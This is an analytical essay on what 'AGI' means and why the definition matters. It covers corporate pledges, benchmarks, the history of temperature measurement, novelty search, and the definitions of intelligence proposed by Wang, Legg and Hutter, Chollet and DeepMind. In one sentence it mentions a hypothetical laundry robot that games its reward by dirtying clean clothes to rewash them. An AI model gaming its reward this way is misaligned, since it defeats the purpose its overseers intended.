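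Chen and colleagues start by assuming that humans have general intelligence. They recognise that some people doubt this, but set that view aside as too far removed from most arguments about AI. *Does AI Already Have Human Level Intelligence?* (2026), a set of notes on their commentary, quotes them as adding that human general intelligence comes in degrees. Nobody can be expected to write good poetry, prove theorems and speak every language, so it would be unfair to demand all of this from a machine. Large language models hold convincing conversations, write passable prose and poetry, solve mathematical problems, suggest scientific experiments and help write software. Chen and colleagues conclude that, by reasonable standards and without a bias towards human ways of thinking, some artificial systems are already generally intelligent.

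They also object to critics who keep finding new things that machines cannot do, calling a hypothesis that always predicts failure just beyond the latest success "a dogmatic commitment to perpetual scepticism". This is a good objection to someone who changes the requirement after every result, but it is weaker against a critic who set a requirement years ago that no machine has yet met.

The definition is the most vulnerable part of the argument. Wang would classify it under behaviour, because it depends on whether a machine can imitate human competence, regardless of how. A researcher who thinks intelligence is the ability to learn efficiently from experience could accept every example that Chen and colleagues give and still reject their conclusion. OpenAI's lawyers in 2019 could have done the same, because a system can be broadly competent without outperforming humans at most paid work.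 Nine months after the commentary, none of the models in Epoch AI's test had met its standard for employees.

A fair comparison between people and models should also consider how predictable their abilities are. People are uneven in familiar ways, and an employer can usually guess from an employee's good work on Monday that Tuesday's will be sensible. A model may do much better than any employee at one task but fail at a similar one that a beginner could do. Whether to call this pattern "general" is partly a decision about how to use the word. Chen and colleagues make a reasonable case for their usage, but they don't give everyone else a reason to adopt it.

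Even so, the commentary is far more useful than Huang's post, because a reader who disagrees with Chen and colleagues can find the premise to reject. If they are right, the September announcements were late, since AGI existed before Astra and before Huang's conversation with Fridman. These disagreements about the date are mostly about what "AGI" means, since everyone involved could look at the same models.

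### A promise to stop competing

A vague term does more harm in a safety promise, because the people whom the promise protects usually have no part in negotiating it. The best-known example is in OpenAI's 2018 charter. The company worried that late-stage AGI development might become a race with too little time for safety, so it committed to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. It left the details to case-by-case agreements, but suggested "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

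This was an unusual pledge for a company. In its essay *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI later listed it among the features of its structure meant to align its incentives with a good outcome. The pledge's two-year trigger sounds precise, and a rival may already have met it, because Legg, of Google DeepMind, gives Minimal AGI a better-than-even chance of arriving before 2028.

OpenAI could deny on several grounds that this obliges it to act. Legg's Minimal AGI is a lower standard than the charter's, and he did not say that Google DeepMind would build it. OpenAI could also decide that its rival is not "safety-conscious" enough, since the charter names nobody else to judge. And the pledge applies only if another project gets close "before we do", so OpenAI would never have to stop if it always believed it was in the lead. If Brockman is right that OpenAI has already reached AGI, the occasion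 for the pledge has passed unnoticed.

A court might not help much either. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, it reached an agreement with California's attorney general, who supervises charities in the state. The agreement, the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), requires the company to publish the charter and describes it as setting out the principles the company will use to pursue its mission. Not For Private Gain, a campaign that opposed OpenAI's original restructuring plans, counted this pledge among the commitments that survived. If OpenAI ignored those principles, the attorney general could perhaps argue that the company had misrepresented them. But the agreement applies only to the company and the attorney general, so a rival laboratory could not enforce it. OpenAI must also give 21 days' notice before it consents to certain changes, such as a new mission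 or a move out of California, but changes to the charter are not among them.

In April 2026, the day before the new Microsoft agreement, OpenAI published *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which lists five new principles: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. None contains the pledge. Altman expects periods when OpenAI will need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve safety problems before going further, but does not promise to stop competing with anyone. Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside. In June, a policy document from OpenAI (2026) described the company's work as "guided by" the five principles.

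Altman did not expressly withdraw the pledge. The new principles include a promise to be "transparent about when, how, and why our operating principles change", so it is awkward not to mention this change. There is still an argument for dropping the pledge. In a personal blog post quoted by Euronews, Altman compared AGI to a "ring of power" that "makes people do crazy things" and said the answer was for nobody to have the ring. Someone who fears concentrated power might well object to a plan for the leading laboratories to combine behind a single project.

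So it is hard to see how anyone but OpenAI could have decided that this promise applied. A signed agreement with a particular rival could have changed that, if it had named an observable trigger and an outside judge. For example, the two companies might have agreed to pause once an evaluator they both accepted found that either one's system could do a specified set of research tasks without help. They would not have had to agree on what AGI is. They might have chosen the wrong tasks, since OpenAI could hardly have known in 2018 which ones to choose, but each company would have known when the other had broken its word. The charter's looser wording did give employees and critics something to quote against the company, which is useful but much weaker than a commitment to stop.

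### The US government's new name for AI

On 29 September 2026, a White House executive order told US federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" as the term for all AI. In *What's In A Name?* (2026), the law firm Arnold & Porter explained that the order left the legal definition of AI unchanged. A company whose duties depend on that definition therefore has the same duties as before. OpenAI and Microsoft, by contrast, kept the name AGI while changing the criterion behind it.

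Researchers generally use "superintelligence" for a machine that far exceeds human abilities, but under the order the term also covers an agency's spam filter. Someone who reads that a department has adopted Super Intelligence will need to find out what kind of system it bought. Lawyers can avoid this ambiguity by citing the statute. A contract or safety commitment that used "Super Intelligence" without defining it would be open to the same kind of dispute that OpenAI and Microsoft had over "AGI", because the term could be read to include spam filters.

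## Does research need an agreed goal at all?

Contracts and safety promises that mention AGI need a definition because someone has to decide when they apply. Research requires no such decision, and many researchers think the field has done well without agreeing on what intelligence is. François Chollet, who designed the first ARC-AGI test, disagreed in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), arguing that progress requires "precise, quantitative definitions and measures of intelligence". But other sciences have made progress on concepts long before they could define them.

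### How temperature got its definition

People used thermometers for more than a century before anyone could say exactly what temperature was. The philosopher Hasok Chang tells this history in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). According to NYU lecture notes of the same title, scientists moved from sensations of hot and cold to thermoscopes, which show that one thing is hotter than another but give no number, and then to thermometers. People first trusted thermoscopes because they mostly agreed with sensations, then used them to correct sensations. For example, lukewarm water may feel hot to someone who comes in from the snow, but a thermoscope will show that it isn't.

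Putting numbers on a thermometer requires fixed points, such as the boiling point of water. Granados Mateo, in *How scientists made temperature measurable*, describes how much work it took to establish them. In 1776 the Royal Society appointed a committee on the problem, because even the best thermometers gave readings for boiling water that differed by several degrees Fahrenheit. Jean-André De Luc, an authority on thermometers, spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to drive out the air, and the water then reached 112.2°C before it boiled. Scientists eventually found that steam at standard pressure made a more reliable fixed point than boiling water.

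A mercury thermometer and an alcohol thermometer can agree at 0°C and 100°C but disagree in between. To find out which liquid expands evenly, a scientist would need a thermometer already known to be right. In the nineteenth century Henri Victor Regnault asked an easier question, whether thermometers of the same kind agree with each other when some detail of their construction varies. Changing the glass in mercury thermometers made their readings differ by over 5°C at high temperatures. Changing the density of the air in air thermometers made their readings differ by only about 0.3°C. This was a good reason to prefer air thermometers, though it didn't prove that they were right. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, proposed an absolute scale based on the theory of heat engines, then revised it as the theory of energy improved.

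Chang calls this process "epistemic iteration". Scientists start with a standard they know may be imperfect and use it to develop a better one. *Measurement in Science*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that scientists can't settle what a quantity is and what counts as measuring it independently, so they refine both answers together. If intelligence is like temperature, AI researchers are right to build rough benchmarks now and let the definition improve along with them.

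But Regnault had an exact question and knew which results would count against an instrument. Henry Cavendish designed an experiment to find the freezing point of mercury, but he had to assume that mercury behaved regularly down to that point. Claude Pouillet later compared three other kinds of instrument, which agreed on a freezing point of about −40°C. These scientists had no final definition of temperature, but their research goals were as definite as the goal of learning an unfamiliar board game from its rules.

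AI benchmarks don't always pass a test like Regnault's. GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 depended on the harness, much as a mercury thermometer's reading depended on its glass. Epoch AI's tasks and the GDPx benchmark also rank different models first at real work.

According to Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), the physicist Percy Bridgman wrote in 1927 that a concept is nothing more than the operations people use to measure it. Length measured with a ruler and length measured with light are therefore different concepts. Bridgman let scientists use one name for both only if the methods gave the same results wherever both could be applied. By this rule, Epoch AI and the makers of GDPx are measuring different things and shouldn't call both of them "ability at real work". Philosophers now generally consider Bridgman's position too extreme, but checking whether two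 methods agree is useful even to someone who rejects the rest of it.

Early thermometers disagreed too, so these conflicts may only show that AI measurement is young. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it "nascent" compared with measurement in physics and psychology. A more serious objection is that intelligence may never fit on one scale. The philosophers Nancy Cartwright and Rosa Runhardt write about "Ballung" concepts, such as poverty, which have fuzzy boundaries and lose some of their meaning when reduced to a single number. *Measure Development and the Hermeneutic Task* (2018) similarly argues that scientists could standardise the meaning of temperature but cannot do the same for quality of life.

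Intelligence may be a concept of this kind. A general factor is a single underlying ability that would explain why a system does well on many different tests. *The Rise and Fall of $G$ in AGI* (2026) argues that this factor "ceases to be well-defined" once models use tools such as search engines and code interpreters, because the ability then belongs to the model and its tools together. It recommends studying the many dimensions of intelligence instead. If this is right, no single definition will emerge, but a laboratory could still choose one dimension and state a goal for it.

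### Growth without a definition

The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a long-term project at Stanford University, suggested in its 2016 report that the lack of a precise, universally accepted definition of AI "probably has helped the ...". According to the report, researchers have followed "a rough sense of direction" instead. AI100's *Defining AI (Annotated)* (2021) reproduces the passage.

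The passage doesn't explain how a loose definition helped, but one plausible answer is that it keeps unpopular approaches inside the field. Suppose AI researchers had agreed in 1976 to define intelligence as something only a symbol system can have, as Newell and Simon's hypothesis suggested. Journals could then have rejected work on neural networks, which store what they learn in the strengths of connections. Neural networks, the approach behind today's chatbots, would have had to develop outside the field.

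Peter Stone, first author of the 2016 report, later warned in his reply to Wang that definitions can be "exclusionary". He also rejected the argument that researchers need a definition to know how to build AI, because he doesn't think AI is one thing that anyone could build.

The report's claim is hard to test, because there is no second AI field with an agreed definition of intelligence to compare with this one. Faster computers and more money could also explain the growth. And growth is a poor measure of progress towards intelligence, since a field that accepts more kinds of work will probably publish more papers even if they make no such progress.

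AI100 also said that "a definition remains important" and offered Nils Nilsson's, that intelligence is what lets something "function appropriately and with foresight in its environment". The panel read this broadly enough to put calculators and thermostats on the same spectrum as human brains. A definition this broad can keep the field open, but a laboratory couldn't use it to decide what to build. The neural network example is also an argument against imposing one definition on everyone, not against each laboratory having its own.

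### Searching without an objective

Experimental evidence suggests that pursuing an objective can make it harder to reach. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, used an evolutionary algorithm to produce small neural networks that steer a simulated robot through a maze. The algorithm tests a population of 250 networks, makes new ones by combining and randomly changing those that score best, and repeats.

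In the ordinary version, a network scored well if its robot finished close to the goal. But the mazes had dead ends near the goal, so this rule rewarded robots for driving into them. A robot that set off along the correct route could score worse, because that route first led away from the goal.

Novelty search ignores the distance to the goal and rewards a robot for finishing somewhere new. The novelty score of robot x is its average distance from its k nearest neighbours:

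ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

Here μ₁ to μₖ are the robots whose finishing positions are closest to x's, taken from the current population and an archive of earlier novel robots. A robot that gets stuck in a corner where many others have finished scores close to zero. Once many robots have finished in the dead ends, a new one can score well only by reaching another part of the maze.

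Lehman and Stanley also tried selecting networks at random in two of the mazes, and used the first two methods to teach a simulated two-legged robot to walk.

| Task | Rewarding progress | Rewarding novelty | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze | Solved in 40 of 40 runs, after 56,334 trials on average | 40 of 40, after 18,274 trials | 21 of 40 |
| Hard maze | 3 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
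| Hard maze with two outer walls removed | 2 of 100 | 5 of 100 | Not reported |
| Walking for up to 15 seconds | 2.88 metres on average, 6.8 at best | 4.04 metres on average, 13.7 at best | Not reported |

In the hard maze, rewarding progress worked no better than choosing at random. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* suggests that this is because measures of progress generally become worse guides as objectives become more ambitious. If so, AGI would be an especially bad objective for guiding research. Computer chess may be an example of this problem from AI's history, since tournaments drew programmers towards fast search.

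But Lehman and Stanley still had a goal. They did not use it to guide the search, but they checked whether each robot had reached it so that they knew when to stop. A laboratory that chases a benchmark without saying what would count as success has a guide but no success criterion.

The novelty search researchers also used their knowledge of the goal to decide what counted as new. They compared robots' finishing positions because solving a maze means ending up in a particular place. When they instead compared only the robots' final distances from the goal, novelty search solved the hard maze in just 11 of 40 runs. Researchers who reward novelty therefore have to decide which differences matter, which is difficult if they have no idea what they want.

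The maze with missing walls probably most resembles a research field. Robots could always finish somewhere new by wandering into the empty space outside, and novelty search nearly always failed. Researchers can likewise produce endless new papers without getting closer to an intelligent machine. They also can't carry out anything like the 250,000 trials that a single run in the maze could take. But people can often see why a failed attempt was promising, so they may need far fewer trials than an evolutionary algorithm.

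Lehman and Stanley themselves warn against concluding that novelty search is "better" than pursuing an objective. They suggest using novelty to find rough solutions and an objective to improve them. Their results are a good reason not to judge every AI project by its score on one benchmark, but they don't show that researchers can succeed without knowing what they are looking for.

### A direction without a border

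In June 2026 the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving compared AGI to a distant region. Travellers who are far away can agree on the direction without knowing exactly where the region begins, and its borders matter only when they arrive.

In 2010, a machine that met almost any definition of AGI would have needed to be much better at language, vision and planning than any existing system. People with different definitions could therefore work together on these abilities for a long time without settling which definition was right.

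The comparison also implies that the choice of definition matters more as machines improve. Suppose two towns in the region are 50 kilometres apart, and travellers approach the midpoint at a right angle to the line between the towns. The directions to the two towns differ by about 3 degrees when the travellers are 1,000 kilometres from the midpoint, and by about 53 degrees when they are 50 kilometres from it. Similarly, researchers who want a machine to do office work and those who want one that learns like a child could have done much the same research for decades before their goals required different work.

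If Wang is right that the five kinds of definition describe different goals, someone modelling a brain and someone who only wants correct translations have had little work in common from the start. Irving's comparison works best for definitions about what a machine can do.

Now that executives have started to announce that AGI is here, the exact definition of AGI matters even on Irving's view. It would have been better to settle parts of it earlier, because a company that promises to stop competing when AGI is near, for instance, has an interest in adopting a stricter definition once it gets close.

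### The field and the project

A field can benefit from having many goals even if a single project suffers from having none. Suppose ten laboratories each spend five years on a different definition of intelligence. If one definition proves fruitful, the other laboratories can adopt it. A single laboratory that divided the same five years among all ten would have six months for each, which is probably too little to find out whether any of them works.

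Two presidents of the main American AI association took different views of this variety. Davis (1998), in *What Are Intelligence?*, welcomed it but also wanted to expose the assumptions behind researchers' different conceptions of intelligence, partly to explain why they sometimes seemed "at odds with one another". His argument is for having many explicit definitions, so it doesn't support projects that leave theirs unstated.

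Brachman (2006), in *(AA)AI More than the Sum of Its Parts*, was more worried about fragmentation. Parts that are not intelligent by themselves may together produce intelligent behaviour, so Brachman wanted researchers to reunite the parts and return to the field's "original mission". If so, a field could perfect every part and still never build an intelligent machine. This is a reason for some projects to make integration their goal, but the rest could continue to work on vision or planning.

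Wang accepts that a field can work without an agreed definition of intelligence, but argues that researchers still shouldn't choose one arbitrarily, because the choice usually determines what their approach can achieve. The need to agree is greatest within a single project, whose members have to make one set of design decisions.

Wang and Stone still disagree about how much the field loses without a shared definition of AI. Wang thinks that groups that mean different things by "AI" will struggle to cooperate or to agree on tests and milestones. He cites a complaint that policymakers can't assess what AI will soon be able to do without a clear definition. Stone replied that governments should regulate particular technologies in particular sectors, because AI is too varied for one policy. He also thinks the field benefits from some projects that aren't directly tied to any definition.

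Stone is right that some AI projects don't need a definition of intelligence. A team doesn't need one to find out why a neural network forgets old tasks when it learns new ones. But the team does need a research goal, and explaining this forgetting is a good one. Other researchers can then judge whether the explanation works, even if they disagree about intelligence. If the team's only stated goal were to advance AI, it would have no agreed way to tell a successful result from a failed one.

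### Do language models count against Wang?

Developers built large language models without agreeing on what intelligence is, which is strong evidence that a field can make enormous progress without an agreed definition. Wang had already conceded that research need not wait for one, so this evidence does little to weaken the argument about projects.

Each project to train a language model also had an unusually exact technical objective. In the first stage of training, the model predicts the next word, or piece of a word, in a text. If it gives the correct word a probability of p, its penalty is −log₂ p, which is 1 bit for a probability of 50 per cent and 2 bits for 25 per cent. Developers adjust the model to reduce its average penalty, and can compare designs by it without having any opinion about intelligence. This fits Wang's advice to have one primary objective. The models would be better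 evidence against that advice if their developers had succeeded while pursuing several incompatible objectives at once.

Language models are a bigger problem for the idea that a project's objective should come from a working definition of intelligence, because they are trained to predict the next word and hardly anyone would define intelligence that way. Wang could answer that the developers had an implicit definition, such as behaving like a person or solving problems that people solve, but he could say that of any successful project. A more informative test would be whether projects with stated definitions do better than those without. Wang's own system, NARS, is based on a very explicit definition but can do far less than current language models. That comparison isn't fair, though, because the companies behind those models have had vastly more money and computing power.

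Language models are also mixed evidence for Lehman and Stanley's argument. Predicting text turned out to be a step towards much more general abilities, and a funder who rewarded only work that already looked like AGI might have missed it. But developers made this progress by pursuing one fixed objective on a huge scale, whereas Lehman and Stanley argue for ignoring objectives.

The prediction objective helps less later, when developers train a model to give good answers. If a student asks for help with an essay, one developer may want the model to write it, while another may want it to offer hints so that the student learns. Both kinds of answer appear in human writing, so even extremely accurate prediction would not settle which one the model should give. Developers have to decide what they want the model to do before they can train it to do that.

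## Can a more exact definition supply the missing goal?

Some researchers have tried to give AI projects a clearer goal by defining intelligence more exactly. Wang and Chollet each define it by how a system learns. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter give a formula for it. Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* compares machines with people instead, as does *A Definition of AGI*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks and 32 colleagues.

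One way to judge these proposals is by Wang's four requirements, adapted from Rudolf Carnap: similarity to common usage, exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, applies the same four and explains that Carnap was lenient about similarity. Carnap's example was "fish", which in everyday use once included whales and seals. Zoologists replaced this concept with one that excludes aquatic mammals, which was less similar to common usage but more useful to science. A definition of intelligence may likewise exclude some things that people call intelligent, if that makes it more useful to researchers.

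Carnap also noticed that scholars arguing about "probability" meant different things by the word. Some meant how strongly the evidence supports a hypothesis, and others meant how often something happens in the long run. No single definition could cover both, so each side kept finding fault with the other's. The word "intelligence" may be similarly ambiguous, because a system's present performance and its ability to learn are different properties.

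### Wang: adaptation with too little knowledge and time

For Wang, a system is intelligent if it can adapt to its surroundings while working with "insufficient knowledge and resources". "Insufficient" is a technical term that covers three conditions, and a robot that delivers parcels in a town could meet all of them. It is finite because its memory and speed are roughly fixed, so it has to ration them. It works in real time because new parcels arrive while it is still planning, and a perfect route is useless if it is ready only after the shops close. It is open because customers can ask for anything they can express in a form the robot accepts, including unusual deliveries.

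Adapting means using past experience to predict what will happen and to decide how to spend limited resources. Wang counts an attempt to do this as adapting even if it fails. If a road flooded on the last three rainy days, a robot that avoids it on the next rainy day is adapting, even if the road doesn't flood this time. The adapting also has to happen within one system's lifetime, which rules out the evolution of a species.

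On this view, the opposite of intelligence is a fixed ability, such as instinct in animals or ordinary computation in machines. Wang doesn't claim that intelligence always works better than a fixed ability. In a town where nothing changed, a fixed timetable would beat the robot. If the street layout changed every night, neither would be much use.

The definition does well on fruitfulness because it rules out designs. Engineers can't give the robot a stored procedure for every task, since it may get a task for which nobody has written one. In Wang's system, NARS, general rules of inference combine in a new way for each problem. Every belief has a value for how well the evidence supports it, which new evidence can change. NARS also divides its time among tasks according to priorities based on its experience. Wang reports that effects resembling attention and forgetting emerge from this without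 separate programming.

In 2022, Wang proposed measuring intelligence by how quickly a system's skill changes. Let S(t) be the system's skill at time t and S′(t) the rate at which that skill is growing. Suppose a town's old routing program delivers 90 parcels in 100 on time every month, while a robot improves from 20 to 50 over three months. The program's S′ is zero and the robot's averages 10 more on-time parcels per 100 each month, so Wang would call the program more skilled but the robot more intelligent.

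Comparing two learners is harder. Improving from 90 parcels to 95 may take more learning than going from 20 to 50, and parcels are not a natural unit of learning. Wang accepts that any choice of test problems introduces bias and that no single test is conclusive. He finds a rank among comparable systems more sensible than a fixed score, although the rank would change as people built new systems.

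Three commentaries from 2020 criticise the definition on different grounds. Stone accepts it as one definition among many, but points out that readers need two and a half pages of explanation to understand it, which counts against its exactness. The sentence is inexact by itself, but the explanation makes it more exact, and no short sentence about intelligence is likely to do better. Rapaport (2020), in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, thinks one-sentence definitions are suitable only for dictionaries and quick overviews.

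Rapaport objected that Wang had defined intelligence but not AI. He proposed defining AI as "computational cognition", the branch of computer science that tries to find out how much of cognition can be computed. His list of what counts as cognition ranges from belief and memory to emotion and consciousness. Wang had already objected that such terms are vague and that researchers who study them separately will struggle to combine their results. Rapaport replied that making the terms precise is part of the work, and that a central system could coordinate separate modules. His definition works well for a field because it is broad and gives researchers a clear question, but a single project would still have to choose which part of cognition to work on.

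Crosby and Shevlin tested how closely the definition matches common usage by considering two kinds of system that it seems to leave out. A "Resilient Expert" has so much knowledge and so many backup methods that it hardly ever runs short of either. Their example is the honeybee, which navigates by landmarks, the sun's position, the polarity of light and its own past movements. A "Fragile Genius" does something extraordinary but copes badly with uncertainty, like a composer who writes dazzling symphonies but can't reliably get dressed. Because of these cases, they wanted success at tasks to count for more.

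Wang had already written that the shortage of knowledge and resources applies to a system's overall situation, so the bee can have plenty of both for navigation and still qualify as intelligent. Crosby and Shevlin answered that an expert might have plenty of both in every domain. In 2022, Wang distinguished skill from intelligence and argued that they need separate measurements. Under that distinction, the symphonies would be evidence of the composer's expertise, and of intelligence only to the extent that the composer had to learn to write them. This keeps the definition simple but moves it further from common usage, since most people would call the composer intelligent after hearing the music.

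Chen objects that Wang's definition is too broad, because bacteria and tardigrades also adapt, and that it undervalues planning. Both objections are weaker than Crosby and Shevlin's. Wang excludes adaptation through evolution, which accounts for most of a tardigrade's hardiness, and treats prediction as part of adapting. Chen's first objection still has some force, because a microbe that adjusts to its surroundings within its lifetime might qualify to a very small degree.

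Choosing this definition means valuing the ability to learn over immediate usefulness. The definition also doesn't specify which tasks a system should learn, so a laboratory that adopted it would still need a purpose.

### Legg and Hutter: a formula for universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter began with the idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they turned this into a formula:

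Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in the set E

- π (pi) is the agent. It is any rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far, and it could be a program or "a human pushing buttons on a keyboard".
- μ (mu) is an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. In one example, a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and keeps the coins if the guess is right. The best policy with fair coins is always to guess one, but a good learner will notice if the coins are biased and change its guess.
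- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it. A long random string usually has high complexity.
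- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Υ (upsilon) is the total, which Legg and Hutter call the agent's universal intelligence.

Legg and Hutter needed weights because E is infinite, and equal weights for infinitely many environments would not add up to a finite total. They favoured simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Almost everyone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 next. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces these four numbers, but gives 58 as the fifth. Legg and Hutter consider it intelligent to expect 10, and want a measure that rewards agents, on average, for reasoning this way.

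The weights can determine which agent scores higher. Suppose there are only two environments, one with a complexity of 1 bit and the other with 3 bits. Their weights are 1/2 and 1/8.

| | Simple environment | Complex environment | Total with weights 1/2 and 1/8 | Total with equal weights of 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Agent B | 0.6 | 1 | 0.3 + 0.125 = 0.425 | 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8 |

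Agent A can't do anything in the complex environment but still wins under the formula. With equal weights, agent B wins easily. The agents are the same in both cases, so the ranking depends on how much weight the complex environment gets.

Complexity also depends on which computer runs the shortest program. Switching to another "reference machine" changes K by at most the length of a program that makes one machine imitate the other, and Legg and Hutter expected this to be small for reasonable machines. But even a small change can reverse the ranking of two agents. If a different machine could describe the complex environment in 2 bits instead of 3, that environment's weight would rise to 1/4 and agent B would win by 0.55 to 0.5. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) later showed that the measure depends so heavily on the reference machine that they called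 it "entirely subjective".

*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that, because of the weights, environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less almost completely determine an agent's score, even though almost all environments are more complex than that. Many things that people want from an intelligent machine, such as running a hospital ward, surely take far more than 100 bits to describe. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to relate intelligence to good decisions in many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Preferring simple explanations may be a good way to choose between theories, but it doesn't make performance in simple worlds more valuable.

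The formula also includes a choice about how to weigh early rewards against later ones. One agent might earn 0.9 in every round, while another explores for 80 rounds, earning 0.2 in each, and then earns 1.0 per round. After 100 rounds the first agent leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 the explorer leads by 936 to 900. Legg and Hutter didn't want to fix a rate for discounting later rewards, so they limited the total reward in each environment to 1. Each environment then has its own trade-off between early and late rewards, so an agent's total still depends on how the environments distribute their rewards.

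The measure also does not depend on what the rewards are for. Chen, discussing a closely related definition based on maximising reward, imagines a laundry robot that learns to dirty clean clothes so that it can wash them again. Legg and Hutter could consistently reply that the reward is badly designed and the robot's intelligence has not failed, but the laboratory would still have to decide separately what to reward.

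By Carnap's requirements, the formula is exact and remarkably simple for what it covers, but its similarity to common usage is mixed. It ranks Deep Blue below a very basic program that records which actions have been rewarded, because Deep Blue can only play chess. This agrees with the widespread view that Deep Blue was not generally intelligent. But Legg and Hutter acknowledged that humans, whose brains are specialised for human senses, might not score much higher than some machine-learning algorithms. That result would count heavily against the formula's similarity to common usage.

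The formula defines an ideal agent but doesn't show how to build one. Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI gets the highest possible score because it considers every environment it could be in, weights each by its simplicity and chooses the action with the best expected future. No computer can run it. Wang objects that AIXI amounts to trying every possibility with unlimited resources. Legg and Hutter had argued that people don't normally judge intelligence by the resources it uses. But most exams have time limits, and any laboratory trying to build an intelligent machine will have limited computing power.

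*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026) rejects Legg and Hutter's definition as infeasible because no finite system can perform strongly in every computable environment. It cites the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which implies that no single method is best for every problem. This objection is stronger against a promise to build a perfect agent than against the measure itself. The theorem assumes that every problem matters equally, but Legg and Hutter give some environments more weight than others, and a system could improve its score without coming close to AIXI's.

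Nobody can calculate the score exactly either, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program that describes something. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledged that it is "not straightforward" to turn the measure into a practical test. Legg and Hutter had already used a comparison with randomness to defend a definition that nobody can fully test. If mathematicians defined a random sequence as one that passes a certain list of tests, someone could construct a regular sequence that passes them all. Legg and Hutter thought it was better to define the concept well and keep improving the tests. This is good advice for avoiding confusion between a concept and a benchmark, but a laboratory that followed it would still have to choose a success criterion.

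### Chollet: efficiency in acquiring skills

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet objects to using skill as a direct measure of intelligence, because a developer can give a machine almost any level of skill by building in enough knowledge or supplying enough practice. He instead defines a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", where the scope is the range of tasks the evaluator has chosen. The definition also takes account of priors, the relevant knowledge the system has before it begins; experience, the relevant information it receives while learning; and generalisation difficulty, how far the test goes beyond what the system has prepared for.

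Chollet's full formula averages over tasks and over the ways a system could learn each one. Its main idea fits in one line:

intelligence on a task = value of the skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Suppose two programs reach the same standard at a new card game, and we can measure the game's difficulty and the information each program used. The difficulty is 12, and the value of the skill is 1. Program X began with 2 units of relevant knowledge and used 4 units of practice, so it scores 1 × 12 ÷ (2 + 4) = 2. Program Y began with 10 units and used 14, so it scores 1 × 12 ÷ (10 + 14) = 0.5. By this measure, X is four times as intelligent as Y, even though they play equally well.

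The definition is fruitful because it gives designers a reason to reject changes that raise a score without improving learning. Adding a million recorded card games would help program Y win but wouldn't make it learn more efficiently. The definition doesn't determine whether to build a neural network, a reasoning system such as NARS, or something else, but a team whose goal was learning from fewer examples could use it to compare these approaches.

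Chollet takes the amounts in his formula from algorithmic information theory, the same branch of mathematics as K, so in practice people have to estimate them. For a language model, that would mean estimating how much of its enormous training text was relevant to a particular card game. The ARC-AGI tests avoid this calculation by using unfamiliar puzzles that require only basic knowledge and offer few examples. A score on them is therefore indirect evidence of efficiency, since two systems with the same score may have needed very different amounts of training.

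The choice of puzzles can also be disputed. Wang agrees with much of Chollet's definition but thinks the original ARC puzzles focus too much on vision to suit NARS. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, describes the risk that such a benchmark measures aptitude for one class of puzzle. A definition can be good even if the test based on it is bad, but a laboratory that uses only ARC-AGI has in effect adopted the test's scope, which is narrower than the definition's.

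*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) supports Chollet's definition but questions whether the "sprawling intuitive notion" of intelligence reduces to it. An experienced doctor who makes an excellent diagnosis is using years of accumulated knowledge, which most people would count as part of the doctor's intelligence. Under Chollet's definition, a medical student who learned to make the same diagnosis from three cases might be more intelligent. Legg and Hutter similarly asked whether a young child, who may learn faster, is as intelligent as an adult, who makes fewer mistakes.

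Goldfeder and colleagues call Chollet's definition inconsistent because he describes human intelligence as general only in a limited sense. This seems a poor reason to reject it. Chollet states that intelligence always relates to some range of tasks, and the human range, though limited, is much broader than chess. But someone still has to choose the range and decide how much weight to give each skill. Chollet chooses human tasks and wants machines to start with knowledge similar to a human's, which makes comparisons with people fairer. That choice would make little sense for a laboratory that wanted to design proteins.

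### Google DeepMind: levels of performance and generality

*Levels of AGI* rates machines by what they can do, regardless of how they do it, and rates performance and generality separately. Its performance levels are "emerging" (about as good as an unskilled person or somewhat better), "competent" (the median skilled adult), "expert" (the 90th percentile), "virtuoso" (the 99th percentile) and "superhuman" (better than everyone). The tasks that count towards generality include learning new skills. Deep Blue was a narrow system at the virtuoso level, since it could only play chess. The paper classified the leading chatbots of 2023 as "Emerging AGI".

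The percentiles refer to people who have the relevant skill. A machine that translates Finnish better than half of all adults has achieved very little, since most adults know no Finnish. To count as competent, it has to match the median person who can translate Finnish.

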